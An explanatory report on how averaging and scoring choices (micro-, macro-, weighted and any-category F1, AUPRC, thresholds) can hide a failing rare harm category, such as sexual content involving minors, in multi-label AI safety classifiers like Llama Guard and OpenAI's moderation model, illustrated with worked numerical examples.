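# How averaging and scoring choices hide weak harm categories in AI safety classifiers

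## How is a classifier that detects several kinds of harm scored?

A safety classifier is a program that checks whether a message belongs to one or more kinds of prohibited content, such as hate, violence or sexual content involving minors. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms use these classifiers to filter what people write and what AI systems write back. Developers usually summarize a classifier's quality in one or two numbers. Those numbers can stay high even when the classifier misses most messages of one kind, which may be the most serious kind. This happens mostly because of how the numbers are calculated from a table of right and wrong answers.

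### What a guard model does

A guard model checks the messages going into or coming out of an AI system against a list of harm categories, called a taxonomy. Each harm category is one kind of prohibited content with a written definition. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of guard models from Alibaba, lists nine categories. One of them, jailbreak (an attempt to override an AI system's instructions), applies only to what users write. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models lists thirteen categories.

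The lists also divide harms into categories differently. OpenAI has a category for sexual content and a separate one, "sexual/minors", for sexual content that includes anyone under 18. Alibaba has a single category for all sexual content. Nobody can work out from that category's score how many of the sexual messages involving minors the model found, so the choice of categories limits what a test can show.

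Guard models give their answers in different forms. Meta's Llama Guard 3 writes a short text that labels the content safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names the categories, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of the word "unsafe" followed by the codes S1 and S3. OpenAI's model returns one overall flag, a yes-or-no flag for each category, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI suggests that developers use the overall flag for a first decision, then inspect the category results for logging, routing and human review. A model can be good at the overall decision but bad at identifying the categories.

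### From labels to counts

One message can belong to several categories or to none, so the task is called multi-label classification. Overlap is common. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) assembled GuardZoo, a test set of 32,460 conversations with 15 harm categories. Of its 16,423 unsafe conversations, 5,776 (35.17%) fall under two or more categories. One of these, a story in which a stage hypnotist manipulates a teenage girl into performing at an adults-only show, is labelled as child abuse, sexually explicit content and non-violent unethical behaviour. A classifier that flagged it only as sexually explicit would be partly right but would miss child abuse, the most important label.

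Scoring begins with a table that has one row for each message and one column for each category. *GMP* (2026), another moderation benchmark, puts a 1 in a cell if the message belongs to the category and a 0 if it does not. The classifier's predictions fill a second table of the same shape. Here are both tables laid over each other for four invented messages, with the true label before the stroke and the prediction after it:

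| Message | Hate | Violence | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| B | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| C | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| D | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Every cell has one of four outcomes. A true positive (1 / 1) is a label that the classifier found, and a false negative (1 / 0) is one that it missed. A false positive (0 / 1) is a category that the classifier flagged wrongly, and a true negative (0 / 0) is one that it correctly did not flag. The hate column has two true positives, one false positive and one true negative. The other two columns each have one false negative and three true negatives.

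The classifier correctly flagged message B, but the message still produces a miss under violence, which is why the counting goes by column. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calls such counts "one-versus-rest" because each category is compared with everything else. It also counts an abstention, where the classifier gives no verdict, as a miss for the true category. This rule is sensible because a classifier could otherwise improve its recall by not answering on hard messages.

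### Precision, recall and F1

Because four messages are too few to show much, the rest of this report uses an invented test set of 10,000 messages with 1,000 positive labels. Some messages can have two labels, so there may be fewer than 1,000 harmful messages. A category's positives are the messages that truly belong to it.

| Category | Positives | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
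|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 800 | 760 | 40 | 40 | 9,160 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Violence | 180 | 162 | 18 | 18 | 9,802 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 20 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 9,979 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The last row shows how the measures work:

- Prevalence is the share of all messages that belong to the category: 20 / 10,000 = 0.002, or 0.2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that truly belong to the category: 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80.
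- Recall is the share of the category's positives that the classifier finds: 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.20.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.32.

A plain mean of 0.80 and 0.20 would be 0.50. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays closer to the lower of the two figures, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 through precision alone. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write F1 as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For the last row that is 8 / (8 + 1 + 16), again 0.32.

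In this formula, a miss and a false alarm each add 1 to the denominator, so they lower F1 equally. Suppose another classifier found all 20 of the messages about minors and raised 85 false alarms. Its F1 would be 40 / (40 + 85), which is also 0.32. Human reviewers could read its 105 flagged messages in an afternoon and find all 20, whereas they would never see the 16 that the classifier in the table misses. An F1 score for a severe category therefore means little unless recall is reported with it.

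Unlike F1, accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct) counts true negatives, which makes it misleading for rare categories. In the running example, the classifier's accuracy is 99.20% for hate and 99.83% for sexual content involving minors, so the category it detects worst has the highest accuracy. A classifier that never flagged sexual content involving minors would still reach 99.80% for that category.

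In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI report that agreement between their data labellers and auditors could be arbitrarily high because true negatives were so abundant. They instead audited a small sample for each category, half of it messages with that label and half messages to which the model gave a probability above 50%, and computed F1 on each sample. This made it easier to see which category had gone wrong and to retrain the labellers on it.

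### Why severe categories are rare, and what a miss costs

Some harm categories are rare partly because of how people draw up taxonomies. Markov and colleagues started with five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and then gave three severe subcategories their own outputs: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. They wanted to capture severity because a call to kill all members of a group can have different repercussions from a claim that its members are dishonest. A subcategory can't have more positive examples than its parent category, and it usually has far fewer.

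The same pattern appears in test sets. Among the GuardZoo conversations with exactly one label, Mo and colleagues count 2,259 for hate speech, discrimination and harassment, 154 for terrorism and organized crime, and 70 for child abuse. But more severe categories are not always rarer. In Markov and colleagues' random sample of traffic, sexual content involving minors (0.24%) was more common than hate (0.17%).

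How much a miss matters depends on what a flag would have triggered. In most categories, a flag leads to a filter or a human reviewer, but a flag for sexual content involving minors can trigger much more. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that the company's child safety team reports all instances of child sexual abuse material, including requests for it, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and immediately bans the accounts. According to OpenAI's account of child safety reporting for the first half of 2025, the center reviews the reports and forwards them to law enforcement. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers who build on its models have a written plan for escalating urgent cases and make a referral to emergency services when a child faces immediate harm.

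In the United States some of this is a legal duty. The federal statute, as published in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires an online provider to report "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of such an offence. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) strengthened the reporting rules. Because the duty depends on actual knowledge, a message the classifier misses goes unreported unless a person or another tool catches it.

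A flag under the wrong category helps only partly. If the classifier marks a sexual message about a minor as ordinary sexual content, the message may well be blocked, but it may never reach the people who handle child safety. A text classifier has a limited role here. The reporting duty may not cover every text that a category for sexual content about minors would catch, and OpenAI warns that its moderation model is no substitute for dedicated detection tools. Still, 16 misses in that category are a different failure from 16 misses in hate, and F1 counts them the same.

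### Thresholds and the precision-recall curve

The counts in the standing example depend partly on the threshold, which is the confidence score, between 0 and 1, above which a category counts as flagged. Someone has to choose this value. A message with a score of 0.40 is flagged at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. The evaluation script in *Opir* (2026), a paper on a family of safety classifiers, uses 0.5 by default. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same, false alarms increase, and precision usually falls.

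The effect on published scores can be large. Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe, and testers must choose whether to count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the Aegis test set, the largest model has an F1 of 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode scores higher, with 82.8 against 68.9 in strict mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives this model an average of 90.0 over seven English test sets of user prompts, but according to a footnote, that average uses the better mode for each test set. Using either mode for all seven gives about 86, which is a fairer guide for users because they have to choose a mode without knowing which test set their traffic will resemble.

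One way around the problem is to score the classifier over all thresholds at once. Lowering the threshold step by step, from one so high that nothing is flagged, traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under this precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, is a number between 0 and 1. *Resolving power* (2023), a paper on such measures, interprets it as the classifier's average precision over the whole range of recall. For example, if a category has two positives among five messages and the classifier's scores rank them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first positive and 2/4 at the second. The usual estimate of AUPRC is the mean of these, (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75.

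Rare categories are the reason many researchers prefer AUPRC to an older measure, the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which plots recall against the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly flags. The standing example has 9,980 messages that do not involve minors. A hundred false alarms among them make a share of only 1%, which looks excellent. But even if the classifier also found all 20 positives, five out of six flags would be wrong. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, illustrates the gap with a case in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision 0.32. (That this equals the F1 above is a coincidence.)

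McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the preference for AUPRC. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, they argue that it is not generally the better measure when positives are rare, and that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups of the data where positives are more frequent. *Resolving power* also notes that a precision-recall curve drawn from a small sample with few positives is an imprecise estimate of the true curve. With 20 positives, for example, each positive message accounts for a twentieth of the recall axis.

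OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports AUPRC for all thirteen categories, from tests that date back to the model's release in September 2024. Sexual content has 0.950 and sexual content involving minors 0.872; harassment has 0.832 and threatening harassment 0.637. All seven subcategories score below the broader category they belong to. The model may be weaker wherever the harm is more severe, but some of the gap may come from differences in prevalence alone. A classifier that assigned its scores at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, so a narrow category has a lower baseline. A high AUPRC means that good thresholds exist, but it doesn't guarantee good results in use, because someone still has to set the threshold.

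### Where a scoring choice enters

The weak category is obvious from the three F1 scores in the running example, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.32, but published results often include fewer scores. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, for instance, reports a single F1 for each method and dataset, pooled over all labels. For tests with several harm categories, the evaluation script in *Opir* reports three overall F1 scores, which differ in how they combine the categories.

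Averaging is the most familiar way to combine many scores into one. A tester can pool the counts of all categories and then compute F1, called the micro-average, or compute F1 for each category and take the mean, called the macro-average.

A tester can also collapse the categories and check only whether a harmful message got any flag. A message about a minor then counts as caught even if the classifier marked it as violence. Partial credit is a compromise for taxonomies with levels. If a message belongs under "sexual/minors" and the classifier predicts "sexual", the prediction earns part of a point because the two labels are in the same branch of the taxonomy.

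The counts behind these scores depend on the classifier's thresholds. A developer can use the same threshold for every category or a separate one for each, and can choose them to suit the rare category or to raise whichever overall score the paper will report.

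## How do micro and macro averages hide a failing category?

Developers usually want a single figure to summarize the F1 scores for all their harm categories, and three averages are in common use. In the running example, where F1 for sexual content involving minors is only 0.32, these averages are 0.933, 0.723 and 0.928. Only the second is low enough to suggest a problem, and one weak category lowers it less as the number of categories grows.

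### The formulas

For the micro-average, the tester puts the pooled counts of all categories into the usual F1 formula, where Σ stands for the sum over categories:

micro-F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN)

The running example has 926 true positives, 59 false positives and 74 false negatives in total, so its micro-F1 is 1,852 / (1,852 + 59 + 74) = 0.933.

The macro-average is the plain mean of the categories' F1 scores, which is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.32) / 3 = 0.723. The prevalence-weighted average, or weighted F1, weights each category's score by its share of the positive labels. Hate has 800 of the 1,000 positive labels, violence has 180 and sexual content involving minors has 20, so the weighted F1 is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.32 = 0.928.

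Some testers report accuracy over all decisions instead. The classifier makes 30,000 yes-or-no decisions (10,000 messages times three categories) and gets 133 wrong, so its accuracy is 99.56%. The share of wrong decisions, here 0.44%, is called the Hamming loss. *A Unified View of Multi-Label Performance Measures* (Wu and Zhou, 2017) defines it along with ten other multi-label measures.

Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that each error is then a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. In multi-label classification the two measures differ, because a classifier can miss a label without flagging another, and because accuracy also counts true negatives. Here, accuracy is 99.56% and micro-F1 is 93.3%.

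### What a total failure costs

Suppose the classifier now stops detecting sexual content involving minors, with no hits and no false alarms, and everything else stays the same. The table compares this with three other ways of handling the category, including the one from the first section, which has 85 false alarms.

| Sexual content involving minors | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 | Accuracy over all decisions |
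|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 4 of 20, 1 false alarm (standing example) | 0.933 | 0.723 | 0.928 | 99.56% |
| Finds none, no false alarms | 0.931 | 0.617 | 0.922 | 99.55% |
| Finds all 20, 85 false alarms | 0.904 | 0.723 | 0.928 | 99.33% |
| Finds all 20, no false alarms | 0.942 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 99.61% |

When the classifier stops detecting the category, micro-F1 falls by 0.002 and accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. Catching four of the 40 hate messages it misses would more than offset that drop in micro-F1. Even going from total failure to perfect performance in the failing category would raise micro-F1 by only about 0.01.

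The reason lies in the denominator of F1. True positives plus false negatives are the category's positives, and true positives plus false positives are its flags, so

F1 = 2TP / (positives + flags)

Pooling adds up the numerators and denominators of the categories' F1 scores separately. Micro-F1 is therefore a mean of those scores, weighted by each category's share of all positives and flags. The weights are 80.6% for hate, or (800 + 800) / 1,985, 18.1% for violence, and 1.3% for sexual content involving minors, or (20 + 5) / 1,985.

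A category's weight depends partly on the classifier's behaviour, and is lowest when the classifier flags nothing in that category. The weight would be 2.0% if the classifier found all 20 messages without a false alarm, but it falls to 1.0% if the classifier flags nothing.

The same algebra applies to a category of any size. If a classifier never predicts one category and is perfect on all the others, its micro-F1 is (2 − 2s) / (2 − s), where s is the missed category's share of all positive labels. That is 0.990 for the 2% category and 0.947 for a category with 10% of the labels.

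The third row of the table is more worrying because the classifier that finds every message about minors scores lower on micro-F1 than the one that finds none (0.904 against 0.931), and it also scores lower on accuracy. The rare category has only 20 messages, so missing them can do little damage to a pooled score, while any of the other 9,980 messages could set off a false alarm. A team that selects its models by micro-F1 therefore has a reason to prefer classifiers that rarely flag the rare category.

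Weighted F1 does not have this fault, because its weights don't depend on how often the classifier flags each category. But the category's weight is fixed at 2%, so its failure still barely changes the score. Weighted F1 can differ widely from micro-F1. In *Performance Metrics for Multilabel Emotion Classification*, Hinojosa Lee, Braet and Springael (2024) built word lists for six emotions from film subtitles and applied them to Reddit comments. With every word kept in the lists, micro-F1 was 0.310 and weighted F1 was 0.504. The gap probably arose because the lists flagged rare emotions far too often, which gave those emotions a large weight in micro-F1 but not in weighted F1.

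Hinojosa Lee and colleagues recommend reporting all three averages, optimizing the weighted one and then checking the macro-average. The check matters more than the optimization here, because in the running example a developer who optimized only weighted F1 would gain more from raising the violence score from 0.90 to 0.98 than from raising the score for sexual content involving minors from 0.32 to 0.99.

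### Macro-averaging dilutes the failure

Macro-F1 falls much further when the category fails, from 0.723 to 0.617, partly because the example has only three categories. Each of K categories has a weight of 1/K, and guard models often have about a dozen. If eleven categories score 0.95 and the twelfth scores zero, macro-F1 is 11 × 0.95 / 12 = 0.87. Twelve categories that all scored 0.87 would produce the same figure, so a reader cannot tell the two cases apart from macro-F1 alone.

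For a given macro-F1, the worst category's score can be lower when there are more categories. No category can score above 1, so if K categories average M, the worst one scores at least 1 − K(1 − M). With three categories and a macro-F1 of 0.90, the worst category scores at least 0.70. With ten categories, it could score zero, since nine perfect scores and one zero average 0.90. With thirteen categories, as in OpenAI's moderation model, macro-F1 could be 0.92 with one category at zero.

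A macro average can hide a weak class even when there are only three classes. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz re-examined a 2017 contest in which 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral, and the organizers ranked them by macro-averaged recall. One of the two joint winners averaged 68.1%, with recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%. The fifth-place system averaged 66.9%, but its recall was at least 64% in every class and its accuracy was the highest of the top eight. Opitz concludes that someone unsure how common each class would be in use might well prefer the fifth-place system.

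Baygin and colleagues give a smaller worked example, with classes of 50, 30 and 20 items. The classifier finds only half of the items in the smallest class, yet micro-F1 is 80.0% and macro-F1 is 75.7%. They note that macro-F1 makes the imbalance easier to see, but that locating the errors still requires results for each class.

### An experiment in which only one average moved

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) shows how far the two averages can differ on real data. The task was to label Reuters news articles with any of 20 topics, and the test set had 1,000 articles. The most common topic, company earnings, applies to about 40% of the articles.

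Kumar first gave a language model one prompt that listed all the topics, with a blank after each for the answer. The model filled the first blank, which was for earnings, with yes for every article. When Kumar reordered the topics, the fault moved to whichever topic came first. The classifier was close to useless for most topics. Its micro-F1 was 41.6 out of 100 and its macro-F1 was 10.9.

Kumar then asked a separate question about each topic, so that every answer had the same position in its prompt. Macro-F1 rose to 38.2, but micro-F1 fell from 41.6 to 40.6, so anyone who tracked only micro-F1 would have concluded that the fix had slightly hurt performance.

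A rough calculation shows that a classifier could get most of the first micro-F1, 41.6, without reading the articles. The 1,000 articles have about 1.2 topics each, or 1,200 labels in all. A classifier that flagged earnings on every article and nothing else would have 400 true positives from 1,000 flags. Its micro-F1 would be 800 / 2,200, or about 36 out of 100, and its macro-F1 would be about 3.

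The averages also moved apart in the other direction. After switching to a version of the model trained to follow instructions, Kumar reported a micro-F1 of 60.6 and a macro-F1 of 67.2. Better wording of the question then raised micro-F1 to 78.1, averaged over three runs, while macro-F1 fell slightly to 66.0.

Conventionally trained classifiers show the same kind of gap. On the Reuters articles, a fine-tuned BERT (a small language model often used for classification) had a micro-F1 of 83.5 and a macro-F1 of 34.0. RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, had 89.4 and 77.6. The two models differ by about 6 points on micro-F1 and about 44 on macro-F1. On a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for six kinds of toxicity, including threats and identity-based hate, BERT had a micro-F1 of 73.6 and a macro-F1 of 40.4. Some of the gap between the two averages may come from the thresholds, which Kumar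 chose to maximize micro-F1 on a small validation set. That choice can substantially lower scores on rare categories.

### Two formulas with the same name

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the name "macro-F1" is used for two different formulas, so a reader may not know which one a paper reports. One is the mean of the categories' F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall across the categories first, then computes F1 from those two means.

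In the running example, mean precision is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.883 and mean recall is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.683. Their harmonic mean is 0.771, almost five points higher than the mean of the F1 scores (0.723), although only the formula has changed.

Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives the lower value, and they derive the exact difference. With P and R for precision and recall, and x and y each running over all n categories, it is

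difference = [1 / (n Σ(Pₓ + Rₓ))] × Σ (PₓRᵧ − PᵧRₓ)² / ((Pₓ + Rₓ)(Pᵧ + Rᵧ))

Each term compares two categories. It is zero when both have the same ratio of precision to recall, and it grows as the ratios move apart. Precision equals recall for both hate and violence, so that pair adds nothing. The whole gap of 0.047 comes from the two pairs that include sexual content involving minors, where precision is 0.80 and recall is 0.20. The second formula therefore raises the score most when precision is much higher than recall in one category but not in the others, which is a common way for a rare category to fail.

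The two formulas for macro F1 can differ by as much as 0.5. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a classifier gets 100 items right in each of two classes and makes 10,000 errors, all of them assigning items from one class to the other. The mean of the two F1 scores is 0.02, but the F1 calculated from mean precision and mean recall is 0.50. If half the errors go the other way, both formulas give 0.02.

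The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently. Suppose a second classifier matches the standing example on hate and violence but finds 7 of the 20 messages about minors, with 13 false alarms. Its precision, recall and F1 for that category are all 0.35. The second classifier scores higher on the mean of F1 scores (0.733 against 0.723) but lower on the other formula (0.733 against 0.771), even though it finds nearly twice as many of the messages that matter most.

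Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1 scores and ask researchers to at least state which formula they use. Confusion between the formulas affected a 2023 competition on identifying the human values behind arguments. According to Opitz, one team learned only after developing its system that the organizers had used the other formula.

### Categories with no test items

A macro-average requires a score for every category, but a rare category may have no positives in the test set. If the classifier raises a false alarm there, F1 is zero. If it raises none, F1 is 0 / 0, which is undefined. The tester then has to choose a convention for scoring the category, and that choice can change the macro-average more than any real difference between classifiers does.

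*Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (Yoon, Ruggles and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy of 135 kinds of environmental obligation, but only 53 of them occur in the test documents. The other 82 were counted as zero, so a flawless classifier would have had a macro-F1 of 53/135, or about 0.39. The best system reached 0.160, which would be about 0.41 if averaged over only the 53 categories in the test.

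Leaving empty categories out, as Kumar's definition of macro-F1 does, removes the artificial ceiling but can make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose the standing example's test set contained no sexual messages about minors, and the classifier raised no false alarms for that category. Macro-F1 would be 0.925 over the remaining two categories, 0.617 if the empty category counted as 0, and 0.950 if it counted as 1 on the grounds that the classifier made no mistakes there. None of these scores measures how the classifier handles such messages, and readers can see that only if the number of positives in each category is also reported.

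Yoon and colleagues justify micro-F1 as the primary score by pointing to the ceiling. The ceiling is a better argument for leaving empty categories out of the macro-average, which they do in a more detailed breakdown. In that breakdown, a system based on BERT had an F1 of zero on all eight test categories with five or fewer training examples. A second system, which looked up category definitions and passed them to a large language model, scored 0.556 on the two categories with no training examples and 0.277 on the six with one to five. The BERT system still had the higher micro-F1, 0.477 to 0.416, because it did better on the common categories, so the primary score hid its failure on those eight. The second system had the higher macro-F1, 0.141 to 0.129.

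### Why no classifier need be best on every measure

These reversals are systematic rather than accidents of a few datasets. *Consistent Classification with Generalized Metrics* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) derives the form of the best possible classifier for an averaged score. Under fairly general conditions, that classifier minimizes a weighted count of errors, with weights that depend on the score. For a micro-averaged score, the weights must be the same for every output (here, every category).

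A classifier that is optimal for micro-F1 accepts the same number of false alarms to avoid one miss in every category, whether the content is hate or sexual content involving minors. A developer who wants to accept more false alarms in the more severe category has to give up some micro-F1. Macro-averaging allows this number to differ by category, but the number that maximizes a category's F1 may not reflect how much harm a miss does.

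Wu and Zhou reach a related result from the confidence scores. Their theory links micro-F1 to how well a classifier scores each message's true categories above the false ones, and macro-F1 to how well it scores the messages that belong in each category above those that do not.

A classifier can rank the correct category first for each message and still rank messages in the wrong order within a category. Suppose it gives a sexual message about a minor 0.3 for sexual content involving minors and 0.1 for hate, and gives a hateful message 0.4 for sexual content involving minors and 0.9 for hate. The correct category scores highest for both messages. But the hateful message has the higher score for sexual content involving minors, so no threshold for that category can flag the sexual message without also flagging the hateful one.

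Wu and Zhou analyse eleven measures. Some count wrong decisions, some depend only on how categories are ranked, and some average over messages instead of categories. Wu and Zhou also cite a 2010 proof by Dembczynski and colleagues that no method can in general optimize Hamming loss and exact match at the same time. Anyone claiming that one classifier is better than another therefore needs to say by which measure, unless it is better in every category.

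### When micro-averaging is the right choice

The case for micro-F1 is that it counts every label once, whatever its category, and so describes performance on the labels as they occur in the test set. Kumar advises using it when label frequencies in the test set reflect those in deployment. Under that condition, it helps with some practical questions, such as how to staff a review team. In the standing example, 926 of the 985 pooled flags are correct, so a manager can expect about 94% of flags in deployment to be correct.

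This condition is hard for safety tests to meet, because test developers often assemble messages from several sources or write them for the test. The running example has forty times as much hate as sexual content involving minors, but hate was the rarer of the two in Markov and colleagues' sample of real traffic. Suppose these two categories had 410 positives each and violence still had 180. With the same recall in each category, the classifier's pooled recall would fall from 0.93 to 0.63.

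Macro-F1 also depends on the mix of messages in the test set, although people often choose it to treat all categories equally. If the test set contained ten times as many messages that do not involve minors, the one false alarm in that category would become about ten, and that category's F1 would drop from 0.32 to 0.24 with no change in the classifier. Of the common metrics that Opitz analyses, only macro-averaged recall stays the same when class frequencies change, because each class's recall depends only on that class's positives. Macro-averaged recall is 0.683 in the standing example, but false alarms don't affect it, so a classifier could reach 1.0 by flagging everything.

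Micro-F1 is also suitable only when errors matter about equally across categories, and matching the test set to real traffic doesn't make that true. If sexual content involving minors makes up 2% of the harmful labels in a platform's real traffic, a classifier can miss all of it and still have an accurately measured micro-F1 of 0.931. Missing a whole category might be acceptable when filtering ordinary spam by topic, but it isn't when a miss means that nobody reports the abuse of a child.

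Researchers seldom justify the average they choose. Opitz read 42 overview papers from five years of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, and found that 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. Only about one in nine offered a sensible argument for it, while 73.8% gave no argument or a stock phrase such as "as is standard". These were general language tasks, so the figures may not carry over to safety classifiers. Macro-F1 was the most common choice. A typical reason given was that the classes were imbalanced. Almost every moderation dataset is imbalanced, and that alone doesn't determine whether the rare class should count for less, the same or more.

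## What happens when one message carries several labels?

The averages described so far count a flag as correct only if it names the right category. Many testers instead count a harmful message as caught if the classifier flags it under any category. This any-category score makes it easier to compare classifiers with different taxonomies, but it can completely hide a failing category. Messages with several labels make this worse, because a classifier gets full credit for a message even if it detects only the common harm in it.

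### When any flag counts

In the running example, the classifier finds 4 of the 20 messages about minors. Suppose it flags 14 of the other 16 under another category, 10 as violence and 4 as hate. Any-category recall for the 20 messages is then 18/20 = 0.90, while category recall is still 0.20. Some of the 14 flags may be correct, since a message can be violent as well as sexual, and others may be mistakes, but any-category recall counts them all as hits.

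Testers usually compute any-category recall over all harmful messages together, which makes failures in the rare category even harder to see. If every harmful message had only one label, there would be 1,000 harmful messages, and a classifier that gave no flag of any kind to the 20 about minors would lose only two percentage points of recall.

A reasonable defence of the any-category score is that a flagged message is blocked whichever label it gets. If a chatbot's only response to a flag is to refuse the request, it refuses 18 of the 20 messages, and a recall of 0.20 would badly understate the protection. The score also avoids penalizing a classifier for borderline choices between categories such as hate and violence, on which human labellers disagree too.

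But most platforms do more than block messages. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) notes that platforms must choose whether to allow a message, flag it, remove it or send it to a human reviewer, often with few reviewers available. Escalation and legal reporting depend on the label, as described earlier, and a child safety team that works from its own queue would see only 4 of the 20 messages.

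Platforms can also apply different rules to different categories. The second task in *GMP* gives models four sets of platform rules, and the set for live chat at esports events forbids insults about gender but permits general insults. If a classifier labels an insult about gender as a general insult, any-category scoring counts it as caught, but the platform would let it through. In the standing example, if a site for crime fiction switches off the violence category, the 10 messages flagged only as violence pass, and any-category recall for messages about minors drops from 0.90 to 8/20 = 0.40. A published any-category score therefore applies only to users who keep every category on.

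### Three ways to score Llama Guard

An early guard model shows how much depends on the scoring scheme. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, described a classifier that Meta built from a language model with 7 billion parameters. It reads the list of harm categories along with the conversation and, like the later Llama Guard 3, answers in writing. Meta's taxonomy had six categories, and the researchers wanted to compare the model with moderation services that used other taxonomies. They used three schemes:

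- **Maximum over categories.** The overall score of a message is its highest score in any category. A message with 0.1 for hate, 0.7 for violence and 0.2 for sexual content gets 0.7. The researchers did not check whether the highest-scoring category was the true one, so this is an any-category score.
- **One category against all other items.** These are the usual one-versus-rest counts, so messages that are harmful in some other way count as negatives.
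- **One category against harmless items only.** The positives are the same, but the tester removes messages that belong to other harm categories.

Inan and colleagues calculated Llama Guard's category scores by comparing each category with all other items. They could do this because they could limit the model's instructions to a single category. The rival services had fixed categories that did not match Meta's, so for those services the researchers compared each category with harmless items only. They warn that this may remove the hardest negatives and produce optimistic results.

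Leaving out messages with other harms can greatly inflate a detector's scores. For example, a detector for sexual content involving minors might flag all 20 true cases, 180 messages with other harms and 5 harmless ones. Its precision is 20/25 = 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89 when the only negatives are harmless messages. Including all the other messages lowers precision to 20/205 = 0.10 and F1 to 0.18. The 180 wrong flags could be every violent message in the running example, in which case the detector could not tell violence from the sexual abuse of children, and this failure would not affect the higher scores.

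Leaving out the harmless messages causes the opposite problem, because it hides false alarms on those messages. Mo and colleagues compute their category F1 scores on unsafe conversations only. Under that rule, the detector above would still have a precision of 0.10, so its false alarms on other kinds of unsafe messages would be obvious. But the classifier from the first section finds all 20 messages about minors and raises 85 false alarms. If all 85 were on harmless messages, its precision would be 1.00 on unsafe messages only, against 0.19 on the full test set.

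*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a stricter design, with 90 categories. For each target category, a language model writes pairs of test items, one that matches the target and one that matches a sibling category instead. The classifier gets the same question about both. A model that detects only general harmfulness would flag both items in each pair and be wrong half the time.

### Detection failures and mismatched taxonomies

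The table gives some of Inan and colleagues' results on prompts (messages from users) in Meta's own test set. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. The counts are for the whole dataset, and the researchers kept a quarter of it for testing.

| Category | Prompts in dataset | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful prompts | 6,769 | 0.945 | 0.764 |
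| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 0.927 | 0.596 |
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| Controlled substances | 566 | 0.944 | 0.085 |
| Sexual content | 283 | 0.692 | 0.231 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 0.798 | 0.035 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 0.842 | 0.417 |

Each classifier's overall score is higher than all of its category scores, which would be impossible if the overall score were an average of them. One reason is that the overall score doesn't penalize a classifier for flagging a harmful prompt under the wrong category. Another is that the random-guessing baseline equals prevalence, which is about 0.48 for all harmful prompts and 0.006 for self-harm. The table can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

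OpenAI's service scored lowest on weapons and controlled substances, mostly because it had no category for either. Its eleven categories at the time covered hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The score of 0.231 for sexual content is harder to explain, because the service did have a category for that. It may have missed messages it was meant to catch, or OpenAI may have defined the category differently from Meta, whose definition includes encouraging someone to engage in specific sex acts, even if the text isn't explicit.

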